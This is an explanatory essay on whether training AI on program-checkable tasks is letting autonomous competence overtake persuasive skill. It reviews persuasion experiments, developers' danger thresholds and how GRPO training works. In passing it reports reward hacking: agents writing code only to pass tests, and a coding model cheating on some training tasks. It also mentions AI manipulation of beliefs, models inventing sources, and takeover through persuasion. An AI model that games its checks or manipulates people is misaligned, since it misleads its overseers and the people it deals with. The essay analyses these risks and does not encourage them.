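# Whether training AI on checkable tasks is ending the lead of persuasion over autonomous competence

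## The claim that AI would persuade before it could act

Several writers on the risks of AI had thought that it might learn to persuade people before it could act independently. Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. From about 2023, the best-known models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, could converse on almost any subject, and researchers soon showed that such conversations change what people believe. The same models were poor at completing long tasks, such as building a piece of software, without someone correcting them along the way. Since 2024, however, developers have put growing effort into training models on tasks that a program can check, and models have quickly become better at working alone, so it is no longer obvious that persuasion is ahead.

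### How a model comes by its abilities

Training begins when a developer gathers a very large body of text (web pages, books, computer code) and has the model assign a probability to every fragment that might come next in a passage. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that did come next, so it is near zero if the model was confident in that fragment and large if the model was confident in a different one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to lower the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of fragments. Nobody teaches the model what an argument is, but learning how sermons, sales pitches and closing speeches to juries usually go makes them easier to predict, so the model learns to argue as it learns to predict text.

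A model fresh from this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training, and preference training is an important part of it. People compare answers to the same request and pick the one they like better. A separate model learns to predict their picks and scores new answers, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The resulting model is helpful and fluent in the judgment of the people who compared the answers.

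Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is also a kind of post-training. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by running code against its tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that pass.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or search the web. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next command. The loop runs until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit. Autonomous competence is the ability to complete long, multi-step tasks in this way without human help. Evaluators usually measure it by time horizon, the length of task they predict an agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs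 to complete it. Researchers usually measure persuasion by attitude shift, the change in a listener's stated agreement that a message or conversation causes, compared with a control group.

The *persuasion-first profile* is the pattern in which a model reaches skilled human level at persuading people before it reaches that level at carrying out long tasks alone. The claim is only about which comes first, so a model can fit the profile while persuading no better than a good door-to-door canvasser. Even a very persuasive model does not fit it if its predecessors could already do a month of engineering unaided.

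### Where the forecast came from

The best-known version of this claim is a social media post of 25 October 2023 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence, and thought this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Lee (2023) reported the post for Fox News the next week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, and Tadepalli (2026) still took it as the starting point for the whole subject in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* His claim is bolder than the persuasion-first profile, since superhuman is a higher bar than skilled human, but also vaguer, since the arrival of superhuman general intelligence is much harder to date than success at long tasks. Altman gave no argument for the prediction in the post. He was still worried about AI persuasion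 in October 2025, when he was more concerned about accidental persuasion by AI than about intentional takeover, according to the summary of his interview in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

The arguments are older than the post. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether AI could take over without agency. He listed six kinds of persuasion tool, including a chatbot that a company first tunes to keep users engaged and then retrains to promote a view, and a "coach" that reads a conversation and advises a person on what to say next. The coach shows why agency might not be needed, since the person supplies the goal, picks the target and does the talking, and the program only has to find words that work. Kokotajlo held that persuasion does not require human-level general intelligence,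 that most of his tools already existed in weak form, and that software with access to millions of conversations would learn faster than propagandists ever had. He labelled all of this speculation, and expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve alongside it.

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, made a more careful case based on how far ahead a system must plan. Long-term strategic planning might take a while to develop, whereas even highly capable persuasion requires planning only over the length of a conversation. A developer could train a model on interactions lasting minutes to hours. Even if the reward depended on the listener's opinion several days later, this would be a much easier learning problem than acting in the world over days to years. The model could also imitate proficient human persuaders,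 and the listener's tone would provide a quick but rough signal of success. Barnes argued that feedback would be cheap too, calculating that $100 million spent on paid listeners at $20 an hour would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations.

But Barnes gave each version of the forecast well under even odds. She put 15% on "highly competent persuasion" becoming technically possible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning, given an investment of about that size. To meet her definition, an AI would need an even chance of getting a person to trust it more than other sources after talking with it, even though the person knows it may be lying and can fake video. She put 30% on a companion program with the influence of a charismatic partner, and 30% on an assistant whose advice people trust above their friends' on questions they cannot check. She called these "very made-up numbers".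 She doubted the forecast because evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in short dealings with strangers, and because political campaigns get small effects from brief contact. She also noted that what people say just after a conversation, which is what most later experiments measured, may differ from what they believe or go on to do.

### The record up to 2025

Newer models have long since replaced all the ones tested in these experiments. The results turned a forecast into something like accepted opinion.

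*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) compared arguments written by people with arguments written by Anthropic's models. It used 28 topics on which few people have hardened views, such as the ethics of space exploration, with a claim on each side of every topic. Three people defended each claim in about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author, and the models wrote to the same length under four different prompts. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated the claim again. Each generation of models moved readers further than the one before. Human writers produced the highest average shift, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, was not statistically significant. Most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all.

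This parity is modest, because the human writers had no particular training in persuasion and a single message gives the reader no chance to object. But the researchers averaged the model's results over the four prompts, which understates how persuasive the model could be with the most effective prompt, the one that allowed it to make up facts and sources.

Conversation gives a persuader more ways to influence a listener. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and in some conditions gave the opponent personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had that information, the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent afterward were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. If 30% of those who debated a person would have finished above a given level of agreement,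 that increase would raise the share to about 44%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26.3% to 161.4%. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage in odds fell to 21.3%, which could well be chance (p = 0.31). Having the same information did not significantly help human debaters. The experiment established that GPT-4 could exploit personal information about its listener, though without that information it did about as well as an ordinary person.

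The result that drew most attention concerned conspiracy theories, a standard example of belief that resists evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. For the treatment group, the researchers gave the model the participant's reasons and instructed it to argue against the theory. The control group discussed a neutral topic. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Belief fell by about 20% in the treatment group, and the drop was still there two months later.

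In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to that article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The number of people in the primary analyses fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the reduction of about 20% remained. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two experiments.

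So the effect is probably real, but it is unclear whether it amounts to skilled human persuasion, because no human persuader took part. A well-briefed, patient person might have done as well in eight minutes. The effect might also have come from the facts themselves rather than from the model's skill in presenting them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) makes that explanation less likely. In experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, though arguing for the truth produced more of the large changes.

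*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pools experiments that compared models directly with human persuaders. Its search, which ran up to May 2025, found seven studies that met its criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. Because the studies used different scales, it converts their results to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive value favours the models. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so there was no detectable difference, and a large average difference is unlikely.

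The average hides real differences between the studies, which account for about three quarters of the variation across the 12 comparisons; the rest is sampling noise. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single message with no conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues entered model, format and topic into one equation, live conversation came out well ahead of single messages, but they warned that an equation with five such terms fitted to 12 data points can easily find patterns that aren't real. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) places the people in these earlier studies somewhere between ordinary members of the public and professionals; there was no large contest against expert persuaders until 2026. The evidence up to 2025 therefore suggested that AI was roughly as persuasive as reasonably capable amateurs, which is some way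 below "superhuman" and arguably a little below "skilled".

Models were clearly not at parity with humans in autonomous competence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimated the time horizon of GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of 2024, at only minutes. An agent built on it nearly always failed at jobs that would take an expert an afternoon. That year, a model could reduce a person's belief in a cherished conspiracy theory by a fifth, but could not be trusted to program unsupervised for a morning.

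The contrast is a little unfair, because every persuasion task in these studies lasted only minutes. Models in 2024 may simply have been better at short tasks than long ones, whatever the subject, and nobody had asked them to persuade someone through weeks of planned contact. This doesn't undermine Barnes's argument, which was that persuasion can work through short tasks. But the early results are weaker evidence that models were especially good at persuasion than they first appear.

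People who accept that AI would persuade before it could act usually give three reasons. Training data contains plenty of text written to persuade but few step-by-step records of someone completing a long project. Human judgements of whether an answer is convincing are cheap to collect. A persuasive message can still work if one sentence is weak, but one wrong command early in a long task can ruin everything after it.

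Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is relevant to each of these explanations. It lets a model practise long tasks that few people have written down, it replaces the human judge with a program, and it rewards recovery from mistakes. Developers have been scaling it up since 2024, and by late 2026 agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models have also become more persuasive over that time. Do they still reach skilled human level at persuasion before they reach it at long tasks done without help?

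## What it would mean for the order to reverse

People who say that autonomous competence is catching up with persuasion may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Autonomous competence is growing faster than persuasive skill.
2. Autonomous competence is closer to skilled human level than it was.
3. Autonomous competence has passed skilled human level and persuasive skill has not.
4. Persuasive skill has fallen.

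Some of these can be true while others are false. Suppose that a developer's best model has a time horizon of 1 hour and shifts listeners' attitudes by 8 points on a 100-point scale, and that its successor two years later has a time horizon of 16 hours and shifts attitudes by 12 points. Suppose also that skilled professionals can complete a 160-hour project, about a working month, and that skilled human persuaders shift the same listeners by 10 points.

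| Invented figures | At the start | Two years later | Skilled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 16 hours | 160 hours |
| Attitude shift | 8 points | 12 points | 10 points |

The time horizon has grown sixteenfold and the attitude shift by half, so autonomous competence is growing faster. It has also moved closer to skilled human level but remains far short of it, whereas persuasion passed that level during those two years. These models therefore fit the persuasion-first profile exactly, even though most people looking at the growth rates would say the gap was closing.

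If the time horizon kept growing at the same rate for another two years, it would reach 256 hours, and both abilities would then be above skilled human level. Persuasion would still have reached that level first. The order would reverse only if agents reached skilled human level while persuasion was still below it. But Altman's forecast was about superhuman ability, and agents could reach that first even if persuasion was the first to match a skilled person.

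When a model passes skilled human level also depends on which humans it is compared with. A model that beats the amateurs in the early experiments might still lose to a professional fundraiser. For long tasks, the date depends on the task length and success rate chosen as well. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 160 hours fails half of all month-long projects, too often for most human contractors to stay in business.

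### Points, hours and ceilings

Points of attitude shift can't be converted into hours of task length, so there is no way to say whether a gain of 4 points is larger than a gain of 15 hours. Even points from two different persuasion experiments are hard to compare, since people's attitudes shift more easily on the ethics of space exploration than on abortion.

Dividing each figure by the skilled human's removes the units, but which capability grew faster still depends on how growth is measured. In the invented example, autonomous competence rises from 0.6% of the human figure to 10%, a gain of about 9 percentage points, while persuasion rises from 80% to 120%, a gain of 40. Persuasion therefore grew faster if we subtract the old figure from the new one, but more slowly if we divide the new figure by the old one, as before. Subtracting treats the scale as linear, where equal steps add equal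 amounts, and dividing treats it as logarithmic, where equal steps are equal multiples.

This choice can change a forecast from less than two years to almost two decades. Growing from 1 hour to 16 in two years takes four doublings, or one every six months. At that pace, the time horizon would reach 160 hours in about 20 more months. If it instead kept adding 7.5 hours a year, which fits the same two data points, it would take another 19 years. Researchers usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale because time horizons have tended to grow by a steady multiple. That scale suits attitude shift less well, because attitude shift can double only a few times before it reaches its maximum.

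Whether a model has passed a particular human level does not depend on the scale, because stretching or squeezing the scale never changes whether the model or the human ranks higher. This is a good reason to ask which of the two abilities reaches a given human level first, and to be wary of claims about which is growing faster, since those do depend on the scale.

A listener who already rates a claim at 70 out of 100 can move only 30 points further towards it, and in practice will move much less. If even a perfect persuader could shift the listeners in the example by only 15 points, a model that shifts them by 12 has almost nothing left to gain, and much more skilled successors might score hardly any higher. Time horizon has no such limit, because there is always a longer task.

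One remedy is to measure persuasion in odds, the number of people who agree divided by the number who don't. Raising agreement from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while raising it from 90% to 96% multiplies them by about 2.7, so the smaller gain in percentage points counts as the larger one. That may be fair, since the last holdouts are usually the hardest to convince, but it is one more choice of scale that can determine whether we conclude the order has reversed.

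The ceiling comes partly from how researchers design persuasion experiments. An agent's success rate on a fixed set of tasks also has a ceiling, at 100%. Time horizon avoids this limit because evaluators can add longer tasks once a model has mastered the short ones. They could similarly rank beliefs by how long a skilled person needs to change them, from a few minutes for an opinion about a toothpaste brand to months or years for a religion. Without such a measure, a levelling-off in attitude shift could mean that models have stopped getting more persuasive or that listeners have little further to move. Including skilled humans in the same experiment helps distinguish these explanations, because if they shift listeners much further than the model does, the ceiling is not yet what limits the model.

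### Danger thresholds as a yardstick

Several AI developers publish thresholds of ability beyond which they would consider a model dangerous, and test new models against them. Which threshold models reached first doesn't necessarily show whether persuasion or autonomous competence is ahead.

Judging by OpenAI's scorecards, persuasion seems to have been ahead of autonomy by about half a year. At the time, the company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including persuasion and autonomy, under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. In the GPT-4o System Card of August 2024, it rated persuasion medium, though only just, and autonomy low. It gave the same two ratings in the December 2024 system card for o1, an early model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The first model it rated medium for autonomy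 was o3-mini, in January 2025.

But a medium rating was much easier to get for persuasion than for autonomy. A medium rating for persuasion required content about as persuasive as typical human writing of the same kind, such as a median news article. The same rating for autonomy required a model to complete multi-step software jobs, such as building a web application, reliably and without help. GPT-4o's political arguments earned it a medium rating for persuasion, although they were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers and beat them in three of twelve comparisons. A model equally far from expert level in both abilities would probably have reached medium in persuasion first.

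In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It continued to track biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Later models have no persuasion rating because of this policy, so the missing rating is not evidence of how persuasive they are.

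Google DeepMind went the other way. The first version of its framework, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The company added manipulation in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" (Google's term for a danger threshold) for it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. So one leading developer dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, five months before another added it, and neither decision followed a corresponding change in how dangerous models were as persuaders.

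Google also sets a lower warning level, called an alert threshold, for each threshold. The table gives the results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). None of the three models reached a critical level in any domain.

| Model | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattack | Harmful manipulation | AI research |
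|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Below warning line | At warning line | Below warning line | Below warning line |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Below warning line | At warning line | Below warning line | Below warning line |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | At warning line | At warning line | Below warning line | Below warning line |

Google relied mainly on results from predecessors to assess two other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) both conclude that the new model is unlikely to reach any critical level.

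Manipulation and AI research, the domain closest to autonomous competence, are therefore tied at Google, since neither is even at the warning line. Yet agents improved a great deal over the same months. On DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 49% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 65%. Although Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about four times as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google judged that it had no meaningful new capability over the older model in any of the threshold domains.

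This is because the threshold for AI research is extremely high. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the "automation" version at a model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A model could complete a skilled engineer's month-long project alone and still be far below this. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a set of machine learning research tasks, where a human-written solution scores 1, and Google still placed it below the warning line.

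Google's manipulation and AI research thresholds do not describe equal steps in ability. The manipulation threshold requires a model that can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in severe harm. That harm depends partly on how well people and institutions defend themselves, so a model could become more persuasive without getting closer to the threshold. Google still labels the manipulation threshold exploratory. It also recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach the AI research thresholds, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly.

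Google can also change its warning thresholds. It had judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025 it revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more closely, and it later judged that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold.

Anthropic's record would lead to the opposite answer from OpenAI's. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI progress. But that policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, and Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Anthropic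 also had no comparable threshold for persuasion when it revised its policy in October 2024, because it thought the ability was not yet understood well enough.

So OpenAI's models reached the danger threshold for persuasion first, Anthropic's reached the one for AI research first, and Google's have reached neither. The order doesn't reliably show which ability is stronger, because one threshold can be easier to reach than another. Similarly, someone who passes a beginner's piano exam a year before an advanced violin exam may still be better at the violin. The thresholds are useful for their intended purpose, which is deciding what precautions a model needs.

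### Ability and willingness

A model that has become less willing to persuade can be mistaken for one that has become less skilled at it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never agreed. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without jailbreaking (tricks to get round a model's safeguards).

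If someone gave these models the same requests and measured the effect on listeners, Gemini would look by far the most persuasive and the others nearly incapable. The results would fairly reflect what a user could get by simply asking, on those topics, but not how well Claude can argue when it agrees to. A Claude model that refuses to recruit for a terrorist group may be excellent at arguing for a change in the tax code.

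A model can also become more willing to manipulate people without any sign that it has become better at it. In Google DeepMind's own experiments, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

Tests of agents have the same weakness. A model that refuses to attack a computer scores zero on a hacking test however good it is at hacking, and one with poor tools or vague instructions may fail a task it could otherwise complete. Google DeepMind warns that its test settings may not bring out a model's full ability to manipulate. The persuasion-first profile describes what models can do, so a fair test of it must elicit their full ability at both kinds of task. A model's willingness strongly affects how much persuasion takes place, but a developer can change it between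 releases, and a determined user can often get round a refusal.

### The argument for a reversal and two rivals

The case that training on checkable tasks is reversing the order needs five premises:

1. Developers have moved training effort towards tasks that a program can check.
2. This has quickly raised the measured ability of agents.
3. Those measurements stand for autonomous competence in general.
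4. The same training raises persuasive skill less.
5. Nobody is training models to persuade by comparable means.

Agents improved after developers began to scale up reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but the timing alone does not show that this training caused the improvement. Developers were also building larger models and better software for running them. If those changes produced most of the improvement, agents might have caught up even without this training.

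It is less certain that measured ability reflects autonomous competence in general. Evaluators like tasks that a program can score, for the same reason that developers like to train on them, so the tests are likely to overstate the general competence of agents trained on such tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 65% on DeepSWE but passed only 26% of the tasks on Agent's Last Exam, a test of desktop computer work. Google DeepMind also judged that the model could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a whole research project without human help. If agents turn out to be good mainly at work that can be checked automatically, then their ability at that work has overtaken persuasion, but autonomous competence as a whole may not have.

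Whether the same training does less for persuasion depends on transfer, meaning improvement in an ability that was not itself trained. Practice at proofs and programs might teach a model to plan an argument and anticipate objections, but it might also make its prose drier and its manner worse. Even if researchers measured both effects, saying that training does "less" for persuasion would still require comparing points with hours. The premise makes sense only if it means that the training closes less of the gap with a skilled human persuader than of the gap with a skilled professional.

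The last premise could become false very quickly. By Barnes's figures, paying people to listen would cost a developer little compared with what AI companies now spend on computing. A company or government that rewarded a model directly for changing minds would give it the same sort of intensive practice that coding agents now get. Ordinary preference training may already do a little of this, since people tend to prefer answers that convince them.

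One objection to the argument is that the two abilities rise together, because both depend mostly on general qualities such as knowing more facts, reasoning more accurately and keeping track of a long exchange. Any training that improves these would help with a sales conversation as well as a software project, so the premise that training on checkable tasks does less for persuasion would be false, or true only by a small margin. A comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro is slight evidence against this objection. The score for AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, while the largest effect that Google DeepMind found on people's beliefs stayed at 3.6 times the odds of a change in belief without AI. But the two models came out only three months apart, and the largest effect can stay the same while smaller ones grow.

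The other rival view is that persuasion keeps its lead. Someone who holds this view can accept all five premises, because they concern how fast each ability is growing and why, while the order also depends on how far each ability started from skilled human level. In 2024, models were much closer to that level in persuasion than in long tasks, so persuasion could have improved slowly and still reached it first.

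## How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works and what it rewards

The argument for a reversal assumes that developers have moved training effort towards tasks that a program can check. Developers have published only scattered figures on how they divide their effort, but researchers have described the training itself in detail. Simple arithmetic shows why this training suits long tasks better than conversation.

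### One training step

Suppose a developer gives a model a programming problem and has it try eight times. The model chooses each fragment of text partly at random, so the attempts differ. A program tests each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

The developer then has to turn these rewards into changes to the model. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

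advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each pass therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

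Training then raises the probability of every fragment in the passing attempts and lowers that of every fragment in the failing ones, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on these changes keeps one lucky attempt from altering the model too much. For example, in *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) sampled eight attempts at each of 768 problems, then updated the model four times. They stopped raising a fragment's probability once it was 27% above its starting value, and stopped lowering it once it was 20% below. The model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

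The size of the push depends on how many attempts pass:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no passes | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no failures |

If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The standard deviation is also zero, so in practice the software adds a tiny number to it or discards the problem. *RePO* (2025) treats this as a notable weakness of GRPO that is worst on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

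A model therefore learns only from problems that it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, about 92% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no pass. A developer would have gained very little by training GPT-4o, with its time horizon of minutes, directly on month-long projects. It makes more sense to begin with short tasks and lengthen them as the model improves. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does something similar. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model began to get most problems right partway through training, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones.

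### From single answers to long jobs

When the model is an agent, an attempt is a whole working session, and the agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it gets a single reward at the end. The developer supplies an environment, which typically consists of a copy of some software, a set of tools, an instruction and some tests. Cursor, for example, trained its first Composer model with tools for editing code, searching it and running commands. Developers usually hide the tests, because an agent that can read them may write code that does nothing except pass them.

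Cursor produces these environments in bulk by taking working software with a large set of tests and having an agent delete a feature while keeping the rest functional. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and the tests check whether it has succeeded. Because nobody has to write down how a programmer would do the job, this method weakens one of the usual explanations for the persuasion-first profile, that training data contains few step-by-step records of long projects. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, although the model found ways to cheat on some of them.

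A single reward gives little information about which of several hundred actions mattered. Under GRPO, every part of the session gets the same advantage. Cursor describes a session in which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes valid calls. If the session passes, training reinforces the mistaken call along with the rest. To correct such mistakes, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

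Another option is to train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, some of them on long tasks in a computer terminal. The version with a critic generally did better when each update used few attempts. GRPO caught up as the number of attempts grew, but it needed more of them per update on longer and more complex tasks, and long tasks are also slow to run.

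Over thousands of problems, training strengthens whatever is more common in passes than in failures. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a habit that all eight attempts share gets no net push. Suppose instead that both passing attempts ran the software before finishing, and only one of the six failures did. The net push towards running it is 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.88, and the push against skipping this step is equally large. For software tasks, the strengthened habits probably include checking one's work, abandoning an approach that isn't working and reading an error message before trying again.

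These habits matter more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it learns to notice and repair half its mistakes, its success rate rises to 61%.

The tests don't measure tone, whether a reader would trust the explanation, or whether the agent has guessed correctly what the reader already knows. If one passing attempt ends with a clear and courteous summary and the other with a rude and baffling one, both get +1.73. Often there is no reader during training. Such training doesn't consistently push a model to get better or worse at these things, though they may still change as a side effect, because the same internal numbers produce both the code and the prose. Cursor trained Composer 2.5's communication style separately, partly with its inserted hints, and said that existing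 benchmarks capture communication style poorly.

### How far effort has moved

OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. It published a graph showing that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with the amount of computing used in training (reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and publicly described its method. By November 2026, Lambert was warning that complete post-training at the frontier was coming to require more resources than many researchers had, much as had happened by early 2023 with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

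In July 2025, xAI reported in *Grok 4* that it had run reinforcement learning for that model "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with over ten times as much compute as before. It also expanded its checkable training data from mainly mathematics and code to many more subjects. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the increase was tenfold over Grok 3.

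The phrase "at pretraining scale" suggests that reinforcement learning took something like half of Grok 4's training compute, but xAI didn't publish a share. The share also depends on whether it measures calculations or cost. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning and 15–35% during pretraining. The same number of calculations would then take roughly twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can account for half the calculations and well over half the cost.

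The highest published shares come from Cursor. Digital Applied reports that Cursor used more compute on post-training for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the underlying model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into Cursor's own additional training. But that figure covers all additional training, not only reinforcement learning. Cursor also built on a finished model from another company, Moonshot, and sells a product for programmers. A developer of general-purpose models has more reason to put compute into pretraining.

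For the largest developers, there is better evidence in what happened to models that shared nearly the same pretraining. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of gains to post-training alone. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that fit this account for o1 and o3. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares pretraining loss, the average penalty for a model's guesses about the next fragment of text, with scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests of ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the values for OpenAI's models:

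| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than either at predicting text but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

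In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. That seems right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of post-training, and o3 also reasons at length before it answers, which takes extra compute each time someone uses it. Anthropic also didn't test all the models under the same settings. Epoch AI finds that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so the timing doesn't quite fit either, because the change of pace appears about five months before o1.

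*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI may have spent more on pretraining or found better methods. Either way, pretraining remains important, and practice on checkable tasks can't explain all of the 2026 improvement in agents.

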